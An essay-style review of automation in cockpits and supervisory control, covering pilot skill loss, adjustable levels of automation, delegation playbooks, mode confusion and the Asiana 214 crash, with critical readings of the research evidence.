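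Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two philosophies and judge neither inherently better. Both manufacturers have strong safety records, and Kahn and colleagues place more weight on applying a philosophy consistently and explaining it to pilots. They suggest that MCAS may have broken one of Boeing's own principles, designing around pilots' past training and experience.

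### Bainbridge's ironies

Whichever kind of limit the aircraft has, manual fallback needs a pilot who can still fly it without automation. Bainbridge objects that the design weakens that skill.

Her argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and they include dealing with the automation's failures.

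Taking over requires physical skill. Experienced process operators change a plant's output smoothly with very few actions, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching the automation may be inexperienced again. If that person takes over and the output starts to swing, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged the controls. Something is probably already wrong with the plant when an operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual.

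Manual fallback also requires two kinds of knowledge. Operators develop general knowledge of how the process behaves by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they rarely need it. They also need to know what the process is doing now, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have this time.

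The operator also cannot prepare simply by watching closely. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. She mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She reads this as a sign of how much people value their skill, though switching to manual might also have kept the operators in practice.

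Much of this was reasoned from a small body of research, but it has held up well. Nylin and colleagues summarise reviews from 2012 and 2018 that found many of the ironies unresolved. The 2018 review also found, though, that aviation had become safer as people learned to deal with them.

Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. This concern is difficult to test on today's senior pilots.

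### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the two kinds of skill separately. They used a full flight simulator and 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All 16 had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying. Eleven still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

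The hand-flying test compared flying on autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned height once in 48 assignments on autopilot and five times in 48 in each of the hand-flown conditions. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 16 pilots only a large difference would have been. Pilots had the clearest trouble when they had to abandon an approach and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions.

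The researchers then took away the flight management computer and its map, so the pilots had to navigate with older radio equipment. Nearly all of them could still operate it, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the published minimum height. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

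For the last test, the researchers introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts pilots to them. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots triggered the warning four or more times.

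This supports Bainbridge's argument more for diagnosis and navigation than for handling the controls. Casner explained the difference to Inside Science by comparing hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bike, which people retain once they have learned them well.

Mind-wandering may be part of the reason. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation's work lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but weaker pilots might also be more easily distracted to begin with. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost through automation.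 The copilot had also been told not to point out problems, which made the test harder than a normal flight.

A larger study, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), is less reassuring about hand-flying skills. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand from the basic instruments. According to the paper's subtitle, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". First officers on the long-haul A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the A320, according to a passage quoted by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. Long-haul crews spend long hours on autopilot, but they also make only a few flights a month and so get fewer landings. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about lack of practice than about automation itself.

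More recent evidence comes mostly from surveys. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports declining manual skills even among experienced instructors. This adds to the concern, but a survey is weaker evidence than a graded simulator test.

### Does practice solve the problem?

The natural reply to Bainbridge is to schedule the practice that automation takes away. She proposed it herself: a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. (Experiments on adaptive automation have since tried returning a task to the operator at intervals.)

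The FAA's current guidance encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially entire flights, with different combinations of the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director switched off. The captain decides when conditions are suitable. The guidance is not binding, but US rules require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including flight without reliable airspeed and recovery from a stall.

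EASA also encourages manual practice but is more cautious, and wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights. European airlines vary widely. Some require full automation except during take-off and landing, and others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA also advises airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether hand-flying makes their flights less precise. That is a sensible safeguard, but it may discourage pilots from practising. Halldale lists pilots' fear of being flagged by such monitoring among the causes of skill loss.

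The evidence that practice works is mixed. The difference between A340 and A320 first officers suggests that regular flying helps pilots handle the controls. But in Casner and colleagues' study, the seven pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training were no better at diagnosing any of the three faults than those who had not. The researchers suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others. With so few pilots, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

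More hours of hand-flying may not be enough, because a pilot can spend an hour following the flight director by hand without once having to work out the aircraft's position. The FAA similarly says that well-known, repetitive exercises may not reveal a pilot's real level of skill, and it recommends adding unexpected scenarios. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, because instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen.

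It is unclear how much practice is enough. The FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for them, and neither simulator study gives a figure. Casner and colleagues suggest another remedy: having pilots follow the automation's work more actively during ordinary flights. They are not sure this is possible, because people find it hard to keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

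## The case for adjustable levels, and who should change them

During hand-flying practice, pilots do the whole task themselves, usually when little else is going on, whereas adjustable levels let them keep part of it all the time. The case for adjustable levels is that workload and risk vary during a job, so the best division of work between person and automation may change from hour to hour.

Automation with a fixed role often helps at the wrong time. In 1988 Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, used the word "clumsy" for automation that gives unneeded help or adds work for people who are already busy. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* gives the example of a runway change in the last minutes of a descent, which forces the pilots to reprogram the flight management computer when they can least spare the attention.

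Hilburn and colleagues tried an alternative in 1997 with military air traffic controllers, using a program that works out the best descent path for each aircraft. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the program came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic. This is a little surprising, because controllers had the same help in heavy traffic when the program was always on. Perhaps they stayed more familiar with the traffic when they worked out descents themselves in quiet periods.

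Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar argument about risk in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University. They propose adjusting a military AI system's autonomy to the mission. High-risk operations would involve people more deeply, with compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds. Urgent operations could use more autonomy, with safeguards. Annett and Giordano do not say which rule should take priority when a decision is both dangerous and urgent, as decisions in air defence often are.

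### Different levels for different functions

The main reason to set a separate level for each function is what happens when the machine is wrong. In a simulation by Rovira and colleagues (2007), participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as distances, but left the choice to the participant. Three others made recommendations by ranking all the pairings, showing the best three, or showing only the best one. The recommendations were correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

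Correct recommendations made people faster, and improved their accuracy more than the plain list did. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced accuracy in all three versions that gave them, but errors in the plain list did not. Accuracy fell further with the software that was right 80% of the time, probably because people had more reason to trust it.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend automating how information is gathered and analyzed to a very high level if necessary, but automating decisions only to a moderate level unless the software is almost perfectly reliable. The experiment supports setting levels separately for each function. It does not show that anyone should change them during operation, because the level stayed fixed in each version.

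### The playbook

In adaptable automation, the person changes the levels. But a supervisor facing the 81 possible combinations of levels counted earlier cannot stop to set each level by hand. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose borrowing a method from sports teams. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who already know roughly what it involves, work out the rest. To do the same, a machine needs to share with the supervisor a model of the task that breaks each play into smaller and smaller steps.

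In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five ways to instruct a machine. A supervisor can state a goal, name a plan, rule something out, require something, or set priorities for choosing between options. The supervisor can combine these, and the machine must report when it cannot comply.

Suppose a coastguard officer has three drones, each able to fly 480 kilometres before refuelling. She calls a play named "coastal patrol", which already includes taking off, flying to the area, searching it and returning. She only has to supply the base and the area, and chooses a 60-kilometre stretch of coast that begins 90 kilometres away. She also requires three trips up and down the coast, forbids flight over an inland bird reserve, and leaves everything else to the planning software.

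The software checks whether one drone can do this:

- Flying to the coast and back: 2 × 90 = 180 km
- Three trips up and down: 3 × 120 = 360 km
- Total: 540 km, which is 60 km too far

The software reports that the plan is impossible. The officer can cut the patrol to two trips, which reduces the total to 420 kilometres, or send a second drone to make the third. She chooses two trips. Later, a drone's camera picks up a drifting boat. The officer takes control of that drone and steers it from point to point while the other two continue their own plays. On a busier night, she might name only the play and the area and let the software choose the rest.

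So the officer changes the level of automation by giving more or less detail, without having to think about levels. Miller describes a working prototype for planning attacks by uncrewed combat aircraft. A user could create a viable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. The prototype accepted named plans and requirements, but not yet goals or prohibitions such as the one about the bird reserve.

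*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, direct the robots from point to point, or do both. Overall, the flexible interface improved system performance, though a game is much simpler than a real mission.

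Later studies give further support. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee review from the US National Academies, reports that playbooks reduced workload even when the available plays did not suit the situation. But the committee also warns that a supervisor who gives only broad instructions may follow events less closely and miss the need to intervene. The officer who names only a play on a busy night runs this risk.

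### What prompts the machine to change

With adaptive automation, the supervisor doesn't even have to call a play. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) separate the designers' choice of what the system will change about its behaviour from their choice of what will trigger the change. A 1992 review by Parasuraman and colleagues sorted the triggers into four basic types, plus hybrids that combine them. The examples and weaknesses below come mostly from Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo.

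| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A military aircraft's defences all switch on when it begins a particular attack manoeuvre | Designers have to foresee the event, and the trigger ignores how well the operator is coping |
| Falling performance | Software takes over identifying targets when the operator misses too many changes on a map | Measuring performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes |
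| Bodily signs | Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity suggests that the operator is overloaded | Faster, but hard to measure reliably in rough field conditions |
| Predictive model | Help begins at a point in the mission where a model predicts that operators will struggle | The model treats all operators alike |

Bodily signs have attracted interest for decades because they might reveal overload before performance suffers, but they have been slow to reach the cockpit. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) note that pilots often still have to select the automation manually in current systems.

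### Experiments on adaptive automation

Bainbridge's proposal to give operators a short period of manual work in each shift is easy to turn into an adaptive system. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of it in 1996. Volunteers in a flight simulation performed two tasks by hand while a third, monitoring the engine instruments, was automated, and they had to catch the automation's failures. One group took back the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. In another group, only people who had been monitoring the automation poorly took it back. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

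All groups were poor at catching failures during the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more. This is good evidence that a brief return to manual work can improve monitoring, at least for the rest of a session. It cannot show whether the method would preserve a pilot's skills over years.

Parasuraman and colleagues later studied the opposite change, in which the machine takes work away from a person who is struggling. In their simulation, each participant supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground robot. The participant had to identify targets seen by the aircraft, reroute the robot around obstacles, answer messages, and notice when icons changed on a map. The experiment compared three arrangements:

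- **Manual:** the participant did everything.
- **Static:** software took over identifying targets at a set point, whoever the participant was.
- **Adaptive:** the software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes.

The groups performed about equally before the software came on. Afterwards, participants with either kind of help noticed more icon changes than those working manually, and reported a lower workload. Those with adaptive help noticed the most. The icon task both triggered the help and measured its success, which could have favoured the adaptive design. However, answers to separate questions about enemy threats showed the same pattern.

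The method would be harder to use in the field. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that a soldier might have to do an extra task just so the system could measure performance, and the measurement might come too late to help.

Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies to estimate the effects more generally. Workload improved by about 0.50 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), task performance by 0.35, and safety-related measures by 0.30. Help triggered by the operator's state had the largest effects, and help triggered by falling performance had the smallest and least consistent.

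These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The analysis counts changes made by people as well as by machines, and compares them with both fixed automation and fully manual work, so some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. The confidence intervals for workload, performance and safety are all exactly 0.50 wide, which is unlikely unless the numbers are very approximate. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term, which was one of Bainbridge's main concerns. Of the two that tested manual performance afterwards, one found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

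### Who should make the change?

A machine that changes the level of automation itself saves the supervisor effort but may surprise them. Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that people might be unable to predict what an adaptive system would do. A supervisor who doesn't notice a change may keep doing a task the automation has taken over, or leave undone a task it has handed back. Skilled operators may also resent a computer that decides when they need help.

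With adaptable automation, people change the level themselves, so they know about each change and it is clear who has authority. But they have to notice that they need help, decide on a level and set it. Vogl and colleagues describe this as an extra task that can intrude on pilots who are already overtaxed. This is another case of the clumsiness Wiener described, because supervisors have to do more work to get help.

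Direct comparisons mostly favour letting people, rather than the system, change the level of automation. According to the National Academies, Calhoun's 2021 review of these comparisons concluded that such adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and users' preferences. She also cautioned that there were few studies.

Jessica Johnson's summary of experiments by Sauer and colleagues helps to explain the result. Under high stress, people who controlled the level themselves worked more actively and felt more confident. Adaptive help triggered by poor performance sometimes increased operators' workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about the machine taking over whenever they perform poorly. In a low-stress experiment, however, no arrangement had a clear advantage on the main task.

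More choice does not always help, though. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information an automated system gave them about itself. More information helped people use the automation accurately, but letting them choose the amount worked no better than keeping it fixed.

The preference for adaptable automation is therefore reasonable but tentative. It is hardest to defend when a supervisor is too overloaded to ask for help. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo considered it unproven that the benefits of delegation would persist under high workload and stress. Sauer's findings on stress are encouraging, but laboratory stress may not match that of an emergency in which the operator has no attention to spare.

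In some compromises between the two designs, the machine asks permission to change the level. In others, it announces a change and makes it unless the person objects. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, applied here to the decision about who does the work. Asking permission interrupts the person, but a busy supervisor may miss an announcement.

Another compromise is for operators to decide before a mission which conditions will trigger more automation. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an adaptive aid for helicopter crews, worked partly in this way and passed simulator and flight tests. This compromise is probably the best one when the critical events are foreseeable. Operators make the choice when they are less busy, and a change should surprise them less if they set the rule for it themselves. For threats to the crew's safety, Parasuraman, Barnes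 and Cosenzo would allow the machine to carry out specific responses without permission.

### Is a scale of levels the right tool?

Some researchers object to the whole idea of raising and lowering a level of automation. Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the numbers on the scale do not reliably measure how much power the machine has. Software that only offers options ranks low, but it may largely determine the decision if it filters the options first and the person has no other way to find out what they are.

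A rating also depends on how broadly the designers define the task, and almost any machine would count as fully autonomous if its task were small enough. The robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, could be fully autonomous on the course but unable to fetch groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they were "semi-autonomous" at the whole task but fully autonomous at following an empty road.

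Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues recommend that designers study interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other at every step. To choose an action, for example, the person may need the computer's list of options and the reasons for its ranking, while the computer may need to know the person's preferences. The researchers also count help that is useful but not essential, such as a warning that a job is running late. Unlike a level number, this kind of analysis might have exposed the problem with the 737 MAX's cutout switches, which also disabled a motor the pilots needed.

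The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a different objection, which is that a single scale from manual to automatic makes more automation look like less human control. He treats them as separate dimensions, so a design can provide a lot of both. For instance, a camera might set its own focus and exposure but let the photographer preview the picture and change either setting.

These critics disagree about what should replace the scale. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues want machines to become better team players. Shneiderman distrusts the idea of a machine as a teammate because it could weaken human oversight. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that concern as valid but argues that people and AI can collaborate as long as people keep the leading role and final authority.

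Kaber and Endsley, who have long worked with levels, defend them on four grounds, which the National Academies summarise. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. They let researchers test systematically how automation affects people. They can change over time, so they do not commit designers to a fixed division of work. They also describe choices that designers must make anyway. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, adds that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could make it more useful for design.

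The last of the four grounds is the most convincing, because designers still have to decide whether a machine waits for approval before it acts, however carefully they map interdependence. But Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing experiments can guide decisions about complex workplaces. This is a more serious problem for defenders of levels, because it challenges the evidence that levels were supposed to make possible.

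Sheridan makes only modest claims for the scale. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he cited the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he doubts that there can be a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expects design to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

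Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, suggests using the rival methods at different stages. Designers would begin with levels to identify workable divisions of labour, then study interdependence in the detailed design and again with prototypes. Once the system was in use, they would observe how people negotiated the work and revise the design. This seems a sensible compromise, because designers would use levels only to describe the options and would test whether an option works.

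### Recent methods for choosing levels

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* offers a mathematical way to check a proposed level before anyone builds it. The method starts with a computer simulation of a driver's perception, thinking and actions. An algorithm queries the simulation repeatedly and produces a much simpler model of how the driver responds. The designers then treat driving as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver, which the automation wins if it can keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver does.

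If the automation has a winning strategy, the designers test it against the fuller simulation. If it has none, they can improve the driver model or give the automation more actions. For example, an alert might be enough if the system detects an inattentive driver early, but the car may also need automatic emergency braking in case the driver ignores the alert. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the driver model, which came from a simulation and not from observing people. The published test used a simplified driving case and did not include the planned cycle of corrections to the model.

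van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, rely on expert judgement instead. Working at the Dutch research organisation TNO, they gave descriptive names to eight levels of automation so that engineers, commanders and policy-makers could discuss them more easily. At "play delegation", for instance, the machine selects a suitable play within the person's constraints, and the person has a limited time to veto it.

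They then designed two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the automation proposed tasks and people chose between them. In the other, people set goals, the automation acted on them, and people could intervene only after it had started. Two naval experts tried both interfaces in a scenario that grew steadily more urgent, and did not prefer either one throughout.

The team therefore combined them in a mixed design. The automation gathers and interprets most of the information and ranks the possible actions, while people can inspect the data and overrule the ranking. Routine manoeuvres happen automatically, but dangerous or escalatory actions need a person's approval. Before a mission, operators can configure these settings and lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission.

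Two more experts evaluated the mixed design. Four experts can help improve an interface, but they are too few to show that it makes operations safer. It is also unclear whether critical actions always require human approval. The general description says they do, but the detailed version also lets them proceed when a visible countdown expires. Under that rule, the machine could carry out a critical action because the supervisor was looking elsewhere. Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion among the design's drawbacks, because operators may misunderstand who is in control when the rules for carrying out an action can change.

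## Does the supervisor know which mode the automation is in?

The Dutch team listed confusion over who is in control as a drawback of its naval interface, and the problem is also familiar in airline cockpits. An airliner's automation can change modes several times in the last minutes of a flight, and the pilots have to track these changes while doing other work. How the automation moves between states may matter more than how many states it has, although adjustable levels, with their many states, seem likely to make the confusion worse.

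Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode confusion to three causes: people may misidentify the current mode, misunderstand how the automation behaves in it, or fail to predict what the next mode change will do. They also point out that each part of a complex system has its own modes, so the state of the whole system is a list of all the active modes. A pilot therefore has to identify several modes, often from several displays, to know the automation's state.

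### How pilots lose track

A supervisor can easily misidentify a mode when two modes look alike. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner whose pilots can set a descent as either a rate or an angle, using the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists three cases of this confusion on the Airbus A320. In 1988 a crew bound for Gatwick almost landed three miles short. In 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error only after descending too low. In 1992 an A320 crashed near Strasbourg, probably because the crew had selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path descends about 800 feet per minute, so this mistake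 makes it descend about four times too fast.

A pilot can also read the mode correctly but misunderstand what it does. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing research in which some pilots wrongly assumed that vertical navigation modes always take their target heights from the programmed flight plan.

Failing to predict a mode change contributed to another A320 crash, at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods explain that the effect of selecting a lower altitude depended on how close the aircraft was to its previous target altitude. If it was within 200 feet, and so already levelling off, the selection put it into a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation does not apply any height limits the pilots have programmed. The pilot probably did not realise he was within 200 feet, so he had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered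 the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user acted. An airliner's automation also changes mode when it reaches a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so its supervisors can make a mode error by doing nothing.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

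Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots understood the automation of the Boeing 737-300. Of their 20 volunteers, 14 flew the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six had nearly finished training for it. Each pilot flew a roughly hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor playing both the copilot and air traffic control. The researchers built awkward situations into the flight and asked questions at quiet moments.

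Few pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route, but unusual situations caused trouble. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers towards take-off power, even after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it.

Only four of the 20 pilots immediately said they would do so, and one of them thought it was simply standard procedure. Thirteen (65%) did not understand what the autothrottle was doing. The other three knew how it worked but did not apply that knowledge until the researchers prompted them. Sarter and Woods call this "inert" knowledge, meaning facts that people can recite but do not use when needed.

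Other questions also exposed gaps:

| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Which two main autothrottle indications should appear during take-off? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew |
| How can you leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's radio beams? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

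Only one pilot could predict the whole sequence of mode indications for take-off. Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio beam that guides the descent. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display.

The experienced pilots coped with the modes by mostly choosing intermediate levels of automation in busy phases near the ground. They set these levels on the panel below the windscreen, whereas at the highest level the flight management computer follows a whole programmed path. When the researchers asked them to join a radio course soon after take-off, 13 of the 14 used a panel mode. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots make such choices because panel modes need less typing and less time looking down, and because they tend to change only on the pilot's command, while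 the programmed modes go through a sequence of changes by themselves.

At 29,000 feet, where they had more time, 11 of the 14 pilots stayed at the highest level of automation and reprogrammed it to descend. They said that switching to a lower level and back would make it harder to keep track of the active modes and targets. So experienced pilots preferred a lower level in one situation and a higher one in another, and both choices gave them fewer changes to follow. This suggests that changes burdened pilots more than the level of automation did, though the researchers recorded which modes pilots preferred, not which led to fewer errors.

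Sarter and Woods also concluded that the six newer pilots tended to use the highest level regardless of the situation. Their figures do not support this, because most of the newer pilots chose the lower level in two of the three tasks compared.

The study was also small and covered one type of aircraft, and the pilots had no independent colleague to correct them. They described how they would abandon the take-off instead of doing it. Two said they would hold the thrust levers back by hand, which could have worked. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would do this in practice. Even so, a misunderstanding about an autothrottle contributed to a crash 20 years later.

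### Asiana 214, one mode at a time

The pilot flying Asiana flight 214 was a captain with almost 9,700 flight hours, fewer than 40 of them in the Boeing 777. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. San Francisco's radio guidance for the descent was out of service, so the pilots were making a visual approach, and they were too high. The table follows the account in *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014).

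| Point in the approach | Pilot's action | Autopilot | Autothrottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nautical miles out, at 4,300 feet | Selects a descent of 1,000 feet per minute | Holds that rate | Controls speed |
| About 5 miles out, at 2,250 feet | Sets 3,000 feet on the panel, in case they have to abandon the landing | Continues the descent | Controls speed |
| Less than a minute later | Selects flight level change, to descend faster | Raises the nose | Adds thrust to climb to 3,000 feet |
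| Immediately afterwards | Disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle | Off | Changes to HOLD and leaves the levers at idle |
| 500 feet | Flies by hand, passing through the correct speed of 137 knots | Off | Still in HOLD, so the speed keeps falling |

All three causes of mode confusion were present. The pilot did not predict that flight level change would start a climb, apparently because he had forgotten the 3,000-foot target altitude he had just set. Nobody in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The pilot also believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would control the speed even after he had moved the levers himself.

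The display marked the change for ten seconds, according to investigators quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. But the pilot had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. At 500 feet the approach looked nearly right because the speed was correct and the aircraft was only slightly high, but the engines were turning at 24% of their rated speed instead of about 56%.

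Once the speed had fallen too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots. The stall warning began at 103 knots, when the aircraft was 39 feet above the water, and the aircraft hit the sea wall seconds later. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The crew were probably not thinking of two other automation rules that mattered. The autothrottle has a "wake-up" feature that normally switches it back on when the speed drops too low, but this does not work in HOLD. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, explains that turning off both flight directors (the pilots' steering displays) while the autopilot is off returns the autothrottle to controlling speed. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this.

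The crew of Asiana flight 214 did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off and then turning one back on. The crew did roughly that, but the two switches were never off at the same moment. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concludes that if they had been, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots.

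### The airline against the manufacturer

According to NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not monitor the speed adequately, and abandoned the landing too late. The board also listed contributing factors, including fatigue, poor supervision and too little training in visual approaches. The most disputed factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

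Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault but also blamed the aircraft. The airline argued that inconsistent logic had disabled the low-speed protection and that the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover (AIN, 2014, *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design*). It also wanted an audible warning when the autothrottle stops maintaining speed (Lowy and Mendoza, 2014, *Asiana Crash Investigators Point to Pilot Mismanagement, Confusion in SFO Incident*). Boeing replied that every system had worked as designed and that the crew had ignored "numerous cues" to abandon the landing. It objected to the board's decision, citing more than 55 million safe landings with the same automation (Thomas, 2014, *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*).

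Wings Magazine notes that the board criticised the autothrottle because it could mislead pilots even when it worked as designed. Boeing was right that nothing had malfunctioned, and the crew would probably have landed safely on a second attempt if they had followed their airline's rule and abandoned the unstable approach at 500 feet. But the number of safe landings does not refute the board's criticism, because it does not show how often pilots were confused and recovered in time.

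During certification of the Boeing 787, which has a similar system, an FAA test pilot had been surprised to find that the autothrottle did not wake up in some modes, Lincoln Daily News reports. European regulators called this an "inconsistency" and suggested a change. Boeing did not change the system, saying that it was already certified and had caused no problems in service.

Asiana also missed an opportunity, because one of its ground instructors knew about the exception but the airline did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it. The instructor said he had warned his students, including the pilot of flight 214. If he remembered correctly, the pilot's failure to use the warning was another case of inert knowledge, and it is a reason to doubt that telling pilots about a trap is enough to keep them out of it.

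### What a list of accidents can show

Gawron's list contains 26 accidents and incidents, from a fatal crash near Miami in 1972 to Asiana 214. In about half of her descriptions, the automation was in a mode the crew did not intend or changed mode when the crew did not expect it. Some crews had selected the wrong mode themselves. In other cases the automation changed mode, as in the fatal crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. During a simulated engine failure, the aircraft unexpectedly began to capture its target altitude, in a mode with no protection against raising the nose too far.

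The list shows how mode confusion can lead to an accident, but not how often it does. The cases were chosen because automation was involved, and the list leaves out flights on which the same automation worked well or prevented an accident. All but two of the cases date from before 1997, so they provide little evidence about newer designs.

Gawron also cites a 1996 FAA review of accident, incident and confidential pilot reports. Lack of mode awareness was a factor in only 6% of them. The reviewers suspected an undercount, since pilots cannot easily report something they were unaware of. The 6% is also a share of reports, so it does not measure how often the problem occurs per flight.

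### Would fewer modes help?

The most obvious remedy is to give pilots fewer modes to confuse. Boeing researchers wrote in 2004 that a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height. Rosenkrans describes a new Boeing design that would need only seven for everything from taxiing to abandoning a landing. Labels such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN" would describe what the aircraft is doing, so pilots would not have to memorise the rules behind each mode.

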